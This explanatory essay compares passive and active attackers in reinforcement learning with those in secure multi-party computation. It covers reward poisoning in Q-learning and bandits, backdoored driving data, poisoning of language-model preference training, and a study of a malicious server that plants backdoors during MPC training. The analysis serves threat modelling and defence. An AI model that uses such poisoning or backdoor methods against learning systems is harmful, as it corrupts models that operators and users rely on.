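# Passive and Active Adversaries in Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning

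## How reinforcement learning is trained and where an attacker can reach it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make decisions by receiving numerical feedback on their results. Engineers use it to control robots, choose which advert a web page shows, develop driving policies for autonomous cars and tune large language models. Other people often have a stake in what such a system learns. A rival may want to copy it, a patient may want the records used to train it kept private, and a trader may profit if it learns the wrong thing.

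A passive attacker only observes the system's outputs, while an active attacker changes the data, rewards, observations or environment, or acts in that environment. Cryptographers similarly distinguish "semi-honest" from "malicious" corrupted participants in a joint computation. The comparison is useful but limited, because in a learning system much also depends on how the training data reach the learner.

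### States, actions, rewards and values

A reinforcement learning agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. It can be a lookup table in small problems and is usually a neural network in large ones. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish reward, which measures how good the present step is, from the value of a state, which is the total reward the agent can expect to collect from that state onwards. A state that yields little reward can still have a high value if states that yield high rewards regularly follow it.

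*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor of five squares. The agent starts in one of the three middle squares, numbered 1 to 3 from the top, and can move up or down. The episode ends when it reaches either end square. Entering the bottom square gives a reward of 1 and every other move gives 0, so the best policy is to move down from every square. A discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step further away is worth nine tenths as much, so moving down is worth 1 from square 3, 0.9 from square 2 and 0.81 from square 1. At γ = 0, only the move into the bottom square would have any value.

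These figures are values of an action in a state, for which the usual notation is Q(s, a). Q-learning finds them by trial and error, without a map of the corridor. After each move the agent revises one entry in a table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the square the agent was in, a is the move it made, r is the reward that followed and s′ is the square it reached. The term maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the highest current estimate among the moves a′ available in s′, or zero if s′ ends the episode. The sum r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the target, a new estimate of what the move is worth. The bracket is the gap between the target and the old estimate, and the learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the update closes.

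Murphy starts with every entry at zero and η at 1. In the first episode, the agent wanders until it steps from square 3 into the goal, and Q(3, down) becomes 1. In the second, the step from 2 to 3 gives no reward, but the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1, so Q(2, down) becomes 0.9. In the third, Q(1, down) becomes 0.81, as the value of reaching the goal spreads back up the corridor one square per episode.

A false reward spreads in the same way. Suppose an attacker alters the record of one move, from square 1 into the upper end square, so that its reward is 2 instead of 0. With η still at 1, Q(1, up) becomes 2. Later updates set Q(2, up) to 1.8 and Q(3, up) to 1.62, so moving up now has a higher value than moving down in each of these squares. The agent moves away from the goal even from square 3, where the attacker changed no records. With a smaller η, each accurate record of the altered move would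 reduce the false record's effect by pulling the estimate back towards 0.

Q-learning can also learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose. Murphy notes that the data may come from older versions of the policy, or from the logs of a system that never used reinforcement learning. Such methods are called "off-policy", whereas "on-policy" methods need data from the current policy. In a problem small enough to store the values in a table, Q-learning provably converges to the correct values if the data keep covering every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably.

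### Bandits and regret

If the corridor has only one square, the task becomes a bandit problem, named after the slot machine. The agent's actions no longer change its situation, so it only has to learn which action gives the most reward. Sutton and Barto give the example of a doctor who chooses among experimental treatments for a series of patients. For each patient, the doctor either exploits the treatment that looks best so far or explores another that may be better.

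In a simulation of 2,000 random problems, each with ten actions and run for 1,000 steps, a greedy learner always took the action that looked best. It found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the others, its first samples of the best action gave low rewards and it never tried that action again. Its average reward was about 1 per step, compared with a best possible average of about 1.55. A learner that chose an action at random one time in ten usually found the best action.

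Regret is the name for this shortfall: the reward a learner loses compared with always choosing the best action or, where there are many states, the best policy. Over T steps it is the sum

Regret(T) = Σₜ [ expected reward of the best action − expected reward of the action taken at step t ]

The greedy learner keeps losing roughly 0.55 a step, so its regret grows in proportion to T. For problems with a finite table of states and actions, Murphy gives a best achievable worst-case regret that grows only with the square root of T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Regret is therefore a natural measure of damage, because an attacker who forces it to grow in proportion to T has kept the learner from ever settling on the best policy.

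In a contextual bandit, the state varies from step to step, but the agent's actions do not affect which state comes next. Murphy's example is online advertising, where the state is the page a visitor is reading, the action is the advert and the reward is a click. Visitors supply the rewards, and anyone can visit an open website, including an attacker.

### Three routes for the data

In offline training, data flows one way, from its suppliers to the learner. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a fixed dataset that an earlier policy produced, though the engineers may not know which policy. The learner takes no actions until training is over, which suits fields such as healthcare and driving, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. The suppliers are the people whose behaviour the log records and everyone who stored, labelled or passed on the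 file. They cannot see how their data affected the learner until the engineers release the policy or its results. An attacker must therefore plant false records before training and predict their effect, perhaps by testing them on a separate learner.

In online training, the current policy acts, the environment returns states and rewards, an update follows, and the new policy gathers the next data. Others who share the environment, such as website visitors, other drivers or opponents in a game, supply part of the data. An attacker among them can try something, quickly see the effect in what the policy does next, and adjust, which makes the attack adaptive. But online training can also be closed to outsiders. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2022) points out that engineers can train a driving policy in a virtual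 environment. If the simulator runs on a private machine, outsiders have no more access to it than they would to a private file.

Many online systems also keep a buffer of past experience and train on all of it, as Levine and colleagues describe. A false record in the buffer can keep affecting updates long after the attacker has left.

Batched training lies between these two. Engineers freeze a policy, let it collect data for a period, update on what it gathered and repeat with the new policy. One of the basic algorithms in Levine and colleagues has this shape on a small scale, since each round runs the current policy through whole episodes before changing any of its parameters. In a commercial product a round may last for weeks. Demontis and colleagues suggest that a car maker could deploy a mature driving policy and update it regularly, as vendors already do with their software. If the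 updates draw on data from the road, then drivers, pedestrians and other cars supply the data, and they can study the frozen policy for as long as the round lasts. They see the effect of what they supplied only at the next release, so an attacker gets feedback on the poisoning once per round. (The similar term "batch reinforcement learning" is another name for offline training, which has a single round.)

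Offline training does not determine how people use the policy afterwards. In service, an offline-trained policy reads sensors and takes actions like any other, and it may meet situations that its dataset hardly covered. Levine and colleagues count this among the central difficulties of offline training. Bystanders can now watch the policy, and someone who can alter its surroundings can mislead it without having tampered with the training data. Demontis and colleagues report an attack in which a printed patch left a vision-guided system unable to grasp objects. Such an attacker may respond to each of the policy's actions, even though the policy has stopped learning. If the operators log what happens in service and retrain on the log, they are doing batched training.

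### Language models

A large language model first learns to predict text from a large fixed corpus, and developers then use reinforcement learning to make its answers more useful or more often correct. In the simplest arrangement, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the reward is a score for the answer. The episode ends after that one answer, so Murphy describes this arrangement as a contextual bandit in which both the context and the action are text. The main methods differ in where the score comes from and in whether the model must write new answers during training.

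In one training method, human raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers use these choices to fit a reward model, a network that assigns a score r(x, y) to answer y for prompt x. They assume that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 88 per cent when y₁ scores 2 points higher.

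The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes answers that score above expectation more likely and the rest less likely. PPO divides an answer's probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that wrote it, and clips this ratio to a range around 1 so that changing the probability further in the same round of updates doesn't improve the training objective. Engineers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, because otherwise the model can overfit to the reward model's mistakes.

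Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh answers. It trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against those of a frozen copy of the starting model. Standard DPO is offline training, and the file of pairs is the dataset. Offline methods are attractive for language because so much recorded text already exists, which is why *LMRL Gym* (2023), a benchmark for language models in multi-turn tasks, concentrates on them.

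Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, trains on fresh answers, as PPO does, but drops the second network that PPO uses to estimate the expected score. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, often about eight. An answer's credit is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In mathematics and programming, software can score answers by checking the final result or running tests. If two answers out of eight are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, each correct answer gets a credit of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If someone marks one of the wrong answers as correct, the credit of each of the two correct answers drops to about 1.29, even though their scores stay the same.

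PPO and GRPO are both online here because the model generates its own training data as it changes. Outsiders may still have no access to that loop. With PPO, they can often influence training through the ratings, which the engineers may collect as a fixed dataset before the loop begins. A company that gathers new ratings from the users of each released version is running the online loop inside a larger, batched one.

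### Watching and tampering under each regime

Offline and online reinforcement learning can each face both passive attackers, who only observe, and active attackers, who interfere. The surveys of attacks do not tie either kind of attacker to one kind of training. Demontis and colleagues record whether an attacker monitors or changes the system's inputs and outputs separately from whether the attacker can alter training data. *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning*, by Lei, Ye and colleagues, distinguishes privacy attacks, which may infer private data without interfering with the model, from security attacks, which do interfere with it, for instance by switching a reward from +1 to −1.

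| | Offline training | Online training |
|---|---|---|
| **Passive attacker** | A hospital releases a dosing policy that it trained on old patient records. An outsider studies the policy's recommendations to work out whether a certain patient's record was in the data (membership inference). | A delivery robot goes on learning as it works. A rival films it from across the street and trains a copy of its policy from the footage. |
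| **Active attacker** | Before training begins, someone slips doctored records into a driving log. The finished car drives normally until it meets a stop sign with a yellow sticker. | A merchant pays people to click on certain adverts, and the live advertising system learns to show those adverts more often. |

The doctored driving log is an example of what Demontis and colleagues call backdoor poisoning, which they warn is hard to notice because the car behaves as expected in most situations. The attacker could alter the fixed dataset but got no feedback during training. When the learner is live, an attacker can find it hard to remain passive. The rival with a camera changes nothing, provided the robot does not react to onlookers, but a visitor who loads a page just to see which advert appears, and does not click, gives the system a reward of zero to learn from.

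## Passive and active adversaries in secure multi-party computation

In the 1980s, cryptographers working on secure multi-party computation (MPC) distinguished adversaries who only watch from adversaries who tamper. MPC is the study of protocols, or fixed instructions for exchanging messages, that let several parties compute something from their combined private data without showing the data to one another. Suppose three hospitals want to know how many of their patients, in total, reacted badly to a new drug, but each wants to keep its own count private. If the counts are 7, 3 and 5, an MPC protocol lets the hospitals learn the total of 15 and nothing else. Protocols can also compute much more complicated functions, such as the outcome of an auction or the training of a neural network on everyone's records.

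### The trusted third party

If the hospitals all trusted a third party, they would need no cryptography. Each would tell the third party its count, and the third party would announce the total. Cryptographers call this imaginary arrangement the "ideal world" and use it as their standard. A protocol is secure if an adversary can learn and do no more in a real run than in the ideal world.

Haagh, Karbyshev and colleagues (2018), in *Computer-aided proofs for multiparty computation with active security*, give the precise condition for an adversary who only listens. Let the view of party i be its own input together with every message it sends or receives. There must be an efficient algorithm, the simulator Sᵢ, that receives only the party's input xᵢ and the final output f(x), and that still produces transcripts with the same distribution as the real ones:

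Sᵢ(xᵢ, f(x)) ~ viewᵢ(x) for all inputs x

If anyone can generate the messages from the input and the output alone, then the messages cannot have told the party anything further.

A secure protocol doesn't have to prevent anything that the ideal world allows. The first hospital can subtract its own 7 from 15 and conclude that the other two had 8 cases between them. It can also tell the friend 70 instead of 7, which cryptographers call input substitution. If the output is a trained model, the standard doesn't limit what people can infer from it, such as whose records it was trained on.

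The definition changes in two ways for an active adversary, who may break the protocol's rules. The simulator may choose the inputs that the dishonest parties send to the trusted party. In most versions, it may also make the trusted party stop before the honest parties get their output, because a dishonest party can always quit a real run of the protocol.

### Kinds of adversary

The usual model has a single adversary who controls some of the parties, called corrupted parties, and pools what they know. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from what it sees. A malicious party may do anything. Abraham's *The power of the adversary* describes two kinds between these: a party that the adversary can crash, and one whose messages the adversary can also choose to drop. In order from semi-honest to malicious, each kind has all the powers of the one before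 it.

Haagh and colleagues point out that security against semi-honest parties rules out accidental leaks, though it may look weak because it assumes that everyone follows the protocol. It also protects against someone who breaks into an honest party's files after the run, because nothing in those files reveals the other parties' inputs.

A covert adversary is willing to cheat but afraid of being caught. A protocol with covert security guarantees that the honest parties will notice any cheating with a stated probability, such as 90 per cent. That may be enough to deter a company with a reputation to lose. The guarantee comes from checks that a protocol designed only for semi-honest parties does not need.

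Adversaries also differ in when they choose which parties to corrupt. Under static corruption they choose before the protocol runs, and under adaptive corruption they choose during the run, using what they have learned so far. "Adaptive" is narrower here than for attacks on learning systems, since it covers only the choice of parties to corrupt. Canetti, Damgaard and colleagues show the difference in *On adaptive vs. non-adaptive security of multiparty protocols* with a two-message protocol. A dealer holds two secret bits and sends the first to Receiver 1, then the second to Receiver 2. The adversary can corrupt the dealer and Receiver 1, but not Receiver 2.

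This protocol is perfectly secure against a static malicious adversary. An adversary who controls the dealer from the start can send false bits, but it could also give false bits to the trusted party in the ideal world. An adaptive adversary can first corrupt Receiver 1 and read the first bit. It stops if the bit is 0, but if the bit is 1, it corrupts the dealer before the second message goes out and sends Receiver 2 a 0. This attack is impossible in the ideal world, because the dealer has handed over both bits before Receiver 1 learns anything. Canetti and colleagues found that the choice between static and adaptive corruption makes almost no difference when the adversary is semi-honest and there are few parties.

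In each round, a rushing adversary waits to see the honest parties' messages to the parties it controls before sending its own. Suppose two parties want to toss a fair coin by exchanging messages. Each announces a random bit, and the coin is heads if the bits match. A party that waits to see the other's bit can then choose its own to get the result it wants. The usual remedy is a commitment, in which each party first sends its bit in a form that the other cannot read and the sender cannot change. They reveal the bits only after both commitments have been sent.

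### A secret in three or four pieces

The parties that do the computing need not own the data. Say the hospitals hire three servers, Parties 1 to 3, run by different companies. The first hospital has to give them its count of 7 in a form that no single server can read. One way is Shamir's secret sharing, which De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe in their survey of MPC protocols. The hospital draws a line with a random slope that starts at 7, for instance

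f(x) = 7 + 2x

and gives Party 1 the value f(1) = 9, Party 2 the value f(2) = 11 and Party 3 the value f(3) = 13. From its 9, Party 1 can't tell where the line starts. It could start at 7 and rise by 2, or start at 5 and rise by 4. (Real protocols calculate modulo a large prime, which makes every slope equally likely. Ordinary numbers are easier to follow.) Any two shares fix the line, so the scheme hides the count from one semi-honest server but not from two that compare notes.

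The servers can add secrets without communicating with each other. If the second hospital shares its count of 3 with the line g(x) = 3 + x, the servers receive 4, 5 and 6. Each server then adds its two numbers. The results, 13, 16 and 19, lie on the line 10 + 3x, whose value at x = 0 is the correct total, 10.

Multiplication is harder, and it accounts for the limit on semi-honest parties. If each server multiplies its two numbers, the results are 36, 55 and 78. These lie on the product of the two lines, 21 + 13x + 2x², which starts at 7 × 3 = 21 as it should. But this curve is a parabola, and it takes three points to fix a parabola:

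3 × 36 − 3 × 55 + 78 = 21

(In a real run, the servers first share out 36, 55 and 78 and apply the formula to the new shares, so nobody sees the 21.) Two servers would provide too few points. In general, hiding a secret from t parties takes a polynomial of degree t. The product of two such polynomials has degree 2t, so determining it takes 2t + 1 shares. The number of parties n must therefore be at least 2t + 1, which means t must be less than n/2. No protocol can tolerate a larger t for every function if the secrecy must be perfect, meaning that it holds even against unlimited computing power.

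Suppose the servers want to recover the 7, and Party 2 is malicious and reports 12 instead of 11. The three reported shares, 9, 12 and 13, do not lie on one line, so everyone can tell that somebody lied, but not who. If Party 1 lied, the line through the other two shares starts at 10; if Party 2 lied, it starts at 7; and if Party 3 lied, it starts at 6. Each explanation involves one liar and two honest parties, and the shares give no reason to prefer one over another.

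A fourth server, with share f(4) = 15, would show which party lied. The shares 9, 13 and 15 lie on the line 7 + 2x, and no other line passes through three of the four reported points, so if at most one party lied, it must be Party 2.

The same count works for any number of parties. When t of the n shares are false, the true polynomial still passes through the other n − t. A wrong polynomial can pass through all t false shares but at most t true ones, for a total of at most 2t, because two different polynomials of degree t meet in at most t points. The true polynomial is guaranteed to pass through the most shares only if n − t is greater than 2t, so t must be less than n/3. With three parties and one false share, the true polynomial and a wrong one can each pass through two shares, which is why the servers couldn't tell which was correct.

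So far the hospital has been honest, but a malicious one could hand out shares that don't lie on a line, and the servers would disagree before they had computed anything. The protocol that Haagh and colleagues checked by computer handles this with a different kind of sharing. The owner of a secret splits it into as many random pieces as there are parties, so that the pieces add up to the secret, and gives each party every piece except one. The parties compare their copies in pairs and complain publicly if two copies differ, and the owner must publish any piece that a majority complains about. With four parties, three hold each piece, so two honest ones can outvote a liar. With three parties, only two hold each piece, so a disagreement is again a tie.

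Designers can raise the limit from n/3 to n/2 if they use a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message, and accept a tiny probability of error. The error arises because the protocol detects altered shares with tags, which a malicious party could forge by a lucky guess. Suppose calculations are modulo 101 and the hospital secretly gives Party 1 the numbers 3 and 4 as a key. It gives Party 2 the tag 3 × 11 + 4 = 37 to go with its share of 11. To pass off 12 as its share, Party 2 needs the tag 40, so it must guess that the first number in the key is 3. It has a one in 101 chance of guessing correctly, which becomes negligible with a prime of realistic size. Party 3 holds a different key for the same share, so both honest parties reject the 12 and recover the secret from their own two shares. Broadcast is necessary because a malicious party could otherwise tell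 the honest parties different things about who is lying. Neither broadcast nor tolerance for error is enough alone if the honest parties must be certain of getting an answer.

De Viti and colleagues note that when half or more of the parties are malicious, no protocol can guarantee that everyone receives the output. This limitation always applies to two-party computation, since either party can leave. Protocols for this setting rely on assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, and they guarantee that honest parties will either get the correct answer or stop.

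### Making a protocol safe against cheats, and what it costs

The GMW compiler, which De Viti and colleagues name after Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, is a general method for turning a protocol that is secure against semi-honest parties ("passively secure") into one that is secure against malicious parties ("actively secure"). Each party first commits to its input and to a random number. The other parties then publish random numbers of their own, and the party must use the sum of all these numbers whenever the protocol calls for a random choice, so it cannot pick convenient values. After that, it attaches a zero-knowledge proof to every message, which shows that the message is exactly what the protocol's instructions produce from the committed input and randomness, without revealing why this is true.

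Each party must commit to its input at the start because otherwise a hospital could compute its first message from a count of 7 and its second from a count of 70, and truthfully prove each time that some input explains the message. Even with the commitment, a malicious party can choose its input before the run starts, and it can still quit. If it does anything else, a proof fails and the others stop.

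Proving that every message is correct takes a lot of computation, so practical protocols use lighter checks. Some two-party protocols use a garbled circuit, an encrypted version of the whole function that one party builds and the other evaluates. The builder makes many copies, and the other party opens a random selection to check for cheating. De Viti and colleagues report that reducing the chance of undetected cheating to 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, takes 40 circuits. Protocols that do arithmetic on shares use tags instead. The parties hold shares of each secret x and of its tag αx, where α is a key that none of them knows. To change x by some amount undetected, a cheater must change the tag by α times that amount, which they can only guess.

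Machine learning is slow under MPC even when every party follows the protocol. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that PUMA, the first MPC system to run a language model with 7 billion parameters, needed about five minutes for each token (a word or piece of a word) with three semi-honest parties. Security against malicious parties adds to this time. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares semi-honest and malicious security for one query to BERT-Base, a small language model. The semi-honest version transfers 17.1 gigabytes of single-use keys and takes 18.8 seconds on a local network. The malicious version transfers 37.6 gigabytes and takes 43.9 seconds, most of it spent delivering the keys.

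The speed gap between actively secure and semi-honest systems is closing where the parties can prepare in advance or trust a piece of hardware. Cheng, Xia and colleagues report in *Mosformer* that an earlier actively secure system took roughly five times as long as a semi-honest one. Their own system uses three servers, one of which may be malicious. It does much of the work before the query arrives and then answers faster than several semi-honest systems. Xue and colleagues generate the keys inside a protected module next to the graphics processor. In their performance model, this reduces the running time of the maliciously secure version to 3.8 seconds, compared with 18.8 seconds for the semi-honest version without the module, but everyone has to trust the module.

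Training takes more work than answering queries because it repeats the whole computation many times and also updates the model. The main difficulty is that training is already very slow with semi-honest security, though active security adds substantially to that time. *MPC-enabled Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training against Malicious Attack* (2020) reported that training small networks with active security took about twice the semi-honest time on a local network and two and a half times on a wide-area network. *SecDVA* (2026) still describes end-to-end training under malicious two-party computation as impractical in realistic applications.

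MPC is feasible for simpler jobs. For example, a fleet of cars can train separately and use MPC only to average their models. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (2026) did this for a small traffic-sign network in under 30 seconds with semi-honest security, and suggests doing the extra preparation for malicious security while the cars are parked.

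### Would a cheat be caught?

Because of this overhead, many designers of MPC training systems settle for passive security. They often argue that the servers belong to established companies, which wouldn't risk their reputations by cheating. In their view, cheating would disturb the training, and the data owners would notice when they tested the model's accuracy.

*Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) tests this argument. In its main setting, clients share out their data among several servers, which train a model on it. A malicious server can't read the data or the model during training, but in nearly all passively secure protocols it can add an error to a multiplication, so that the result is x · y + ε instead of x · y. It must choose ε without knowing x or y.

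The hospital example shows how easy this is. When the three servers multiplied 7 by 3, Party 2 contributed 55. If it contributes 56, the formula gives 18 instead of 21, and the error would be −3 whatever the two secrets were. The other servers cannot detect the error, because some parabola passes through any three points.

Training consists largely of multiplications. At each step the servers compute a gradient, which shows how to change each of the model's parameters to reduce its error on the current examples. A malicious server can use additive errors to shift a gradient by any fixed amount. To find a useful amount, Jagielski and colleagues had the attacker train its own model on separate data, compute the gradient that would plant a backdoor in it, and add this gradient to the hidden one. The backdoor was meant to make the model classify any input of one class as another whenever the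 input's first feature was 1.

In logistic regression, a simple linear model, the backdoor worked on more than 99.9 per cent of test inputs that carried the trigger, for each of three datasets. A similar attack made the model misclassify five chosen examples every time. Average accuracy never fell by more than 2.3 per cent. Borrowed gradients do not work on neural networks, because two networks can behave alike with very different parameters. The attacker instead took over a single neuron in the network, made it respond to the trigger and connected it strongly to the target class. This attack also succeeded almost every time, and accuracy fell by no more than 4 per cent.

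A server can also expose training data by tampering with the step that turns the model's scores into probabilities, which lets it exaggerate one record's gradient in the direction of a wrong class. The model then learns that record as if it were a mislabelled outlier, which models tend to memorise. After training, the attacker examines the finished model for traces of the record. For logistic regression on the Texas dataset of hospital records, tampering raised the share of training records that membership inference identified from 3.0 to 76.0 per cent, at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand. To target a particular patient, the server must know the order in which the protocol processes the records.

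Some of the attacks would be detectable. In the most drastic one, the server multiplied the gradient of a single image by 10,000 in the last round of training, so that the image overwrote the model's parameters. The attacker could then recover a nearly perfect copy of the image, but the model's accuracy dropped to that of random guessing. Jagielski and colleagues also class their attacks on fairness as detectable. In one of these, five parties each contributed census data from a different US state, and the attack cut a neural network's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points for California and by 2.7 on average for the other states. Even the membership attack, which they list as stealthy, reduced one neural network's accuracy by 8 per cent.

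These results come from a simulator that ran the training in the clear and injected the errors at the right places. It used small models and ordinary decimal arithmetic instead of the rounded numbers of real MPC, so the results are a poor guide to how well the attacks would work on a large network. Jagielski and colleagues tested only classifiers, but a malicious server could inject the same kind of error into a policy network's gradients, which are also computed with multiplications.

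The experiments are more convincing as a test of the argument about reputation. One kind of undetected cheating is enough to refute that argument, and the backdoor in a linear model is one. The data owners could not spot a 2 per cent loss of accuracy because they have no honest run for comparison. Since a backdoored model passes the test, fear of exposure would do little to deter a company from cheating.

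Full active security would stop all of these attacks. Jagielski and colleagues also consider protecting only the step that computes the probabilities, which takes less than 1 per cent of the computing time in one existing system. This would block the attacks that exaggerate gradients, including the one on hospital records, but not the backdoors.

They suggest spot checks against the backdoors. One of their attacks altered about 1.5 million multiplications, so checking a random one in every 50,000 multiplications would miss the attack less than once in a trillion runs. They do not know how to build a check that keeps the savings and hides from the attacker, until it runs, which multiplications it will cover. An attacker who expected spot checks could also make fewer, larger changes.

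## How to describe the attacker of a learning system

Spot checks on a cheating server work or fail depending on how much it changes and what it knows when it acts. The words "passive" and "active" convey neither. To judge how exposed a learning system is, list every person or system in contact with it and answer five questions about each:

- What can they see, and when?
- What can they change?
- How much can they change?
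- What have they already seen when they commit to a change?
- What do they want to achieve?

A list of possible attackers should include trusted people, such as engineers and data labellers, because anyone who steals a labeller's password can do whatever the labeller could.

### A news site with two articles

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) uses a news site to explain how an attacker can mislead a bandit algorithm. In a small version of the example, the site has two articles, A and B, and shows one of them to each visitor. A click gives a reward of 1 and no click gives 0. Suppose 12 per cent of ordinary readers click on A when they see it, 8 per cent click on B, and the site has 10,000 visits a day. The site doesn't know these percentages, so its algorithm has to learn from the clicks that A is better.

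The site can update its policy nightly or after every visitor. If it updates nightly, it follows one policy all day, perhaps showing A to 90 per cent of visitors and B to the rest, and trains overnight on a stored log of their responses. This is batched training, although Liu and Shroff call an attack on the stored log "offline". If it updates after every visitor, each response (including a decision not to click) can change what the next visitor sees, so the site is training online.

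### Answering the questions

An attacker with black-box access sees only a model's outputs, while one with white-box access also sees its parameters and internal calculations. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) measured the difference for membership inference against a publicly available image classifier. The black-box attacker was right 54.5 per cent of the time and the white-box attacker 74.3 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (Mazzone, Everts and colleagues, 2024) studied attackers between these two, who see only some layers of a neural network. Demontis and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, an attacker may also see the system's observations or actions after a delay of a few seconds, when the state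 has already changed. Such an attacker can still copy the policy but cannot react in time to mislead its next action.

The taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025) is a useful checklist of an attacker's capabilities. It covers control over the training data (with or without their labels), the model's parameters, the source code and the inputs to the finished model, as well as the ability to query the model. For reinforcement learning, the checklist also needs entries for rewards, sensors and the environment. An attacker who hacks a car's camera changes what the policy observes without changing the road, while one who leaves a box on the road changes the environment itself.

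The limit on how much an attacker can change is the corruption budget, which researchers measure in several ways. Xu, Wang and Singh (2024), in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, add up the sizes of all the changes:

Σₜ |c(t)| ≤ C

Here c(t) is the amount the attacker adds to the reward at step t, and C is the budget. At the news site, turning a click into a non-click or the reverse changes the reward by 1, so a budget of 50 allows 50 reversals. Liu and Shroff use the same sum for attacks during online training, but for attacks on a stored log they take the square root of the sum of squares. Under that measure, the same 50 reversals total about 7.1, so budgets from different papers may not be comparable.

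Other researchers limit the share of the data that the attacker can change. In *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024), the attacker may arbitrarily alter at most a fraction ε of the observed rewards. Under the older Huber model, which *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses, each reward is corrupted with probability ε. With ε at 0.5 per cent and 10,000 visits, the Q-learning attacker can choose up to 50 responses to alter. Under the Huber model, the responses are selected at random, and their number will usually fall between 36 and 64. Limiting the share does not limit the size of each change. That hardly matters for clicks, which can only be 0 or 1, but if the reward were the money a reader spends, one false record could outweigh thousands of true ones.

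Papers use conflicting adjectives to describe when an attacker commits to its change. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) calls an attacker "strong" if it sees the learner's current action before choosing a change, "medium" if it must choose before that action, and "weak" if its plan does not respond to the learner at all. Xu and colleagues use "weak" for the attacker that Wang and colleagues call medium. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, a "non-adaptive" attacker has no record of the agent's earlier behaviour but still sees the agent's latest action and reward, so Wang and colleagues would call it strong. Because the labels conflict, it is safer to state what the attacker has seen when it decides.

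NIST sorts attackers' goals into compromising privacy, disrupting availability and violating integrity, which roughly correspond to extracting information, degrading performance and installing a chosen behaviour. The boundaries between these categories are blurred. Demontis and colleagues count teaching an agent an entirely different policy as an attack on availability, because the agent no longer does its job, but teaching it that policy for a few situations as an attack on integrity. A concrete goal, such as "the site shows B to more than half of tomorrow's visitors", avoids this ambiguity and gives a tester something to measure.

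### Three attackers of the news site

Suppose a site has three attackers. A competitor wants to know which article readers prefer without paying for an experiment. A user who wrote article B wants more people to see it and has fifty accounts, each of which can visit once a day. An insider with access to the logs has a grudge and wants the site to lose clicks.

| | Competitor who watches | User with fifty accounts | Insider with access to the logs |
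|---|---|---|---|
| **Sees** | The article shown to each of a few hundred readers | The article shown to each account | Every article shown and every click |
| **Can change** | Nothing | Whether each account clicks | Any recorded response |
| **How much** | None | At most 50 responses a day, or 0.5 per cent | All 10,000, or as many as an audit would miss |
| **Has seen before committing, with nightly updates** | Does not apply | The article on the screen and the effect of earlier days' clicks | The whole day's log |
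| **Has seen before committing, with updates after every click** | Does not apply | The article on the screen and what the site showed after the other accounts' clicks | Everything so far, but no later responses |
| **Goal** | Extract information | Install a chosen behaviour | Degrade performance |

The competitor is passive only if they don't visit the site, since even a visit without a click becomes training data. They could instead ask a few hundred regular readers for screenshots from their normal visits. If the site updates its policy nightly, all of one day's screenshots come from the same policy, so if 180 out of 200 show A, the policy probably favors A. If the site updates after every click, the policy may change while the competitor is collecting screenshots.

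The user with fifty accounts always sees the article before deciding whether to click. Malicious users of recommendation systems have this advantage, which Xu and colleagues give as a reason to plan for an attacker who moves second. The update schedule affects how soon the user finds out what the clicks achieved. With nightly updates, all fifty accounts face the same policy and the user must wait until morning. With updates after every click, the user can click from one account and check for a change by loading the page from the next. A single page is weak evidence of the click's effect, though, because the site may choose articles partly at random and thousands of other people are also clicking.

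If the site updates its algorithm nightly, the insider can read the whole day's log, work out the smallest set of changes that would put B ahead, and make them before the site trains. If it updates after every click, editing the log is too late unless the site retrains on it, because the algorithm has already learned from each response. The insider then needs access to the data on their way from the reader to the algorithm, and must decide whether to change each response without knowing what will follow. In return, each successful change affects which article the algorithm chooses next, and that choice determines which data it gathers.

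With only two articles, the insider and the user want the same thing, because promoting B is the only way to make the site lose clicks. On a site with ten articles, their attacks could differ, because the insider would be content to promote any bad article.

### Where the comparison with secure computation holds

In both fields, protecting a system against observers does not protect it against people who interfere. Jagielski and colleagues showed this for training protocols with only semi-honest security, where one server could plant a backdoor without seeing any data. Likewise, even if the news site hid its algorithm and click statistics completely, the user with fifty accounts could still click on B.

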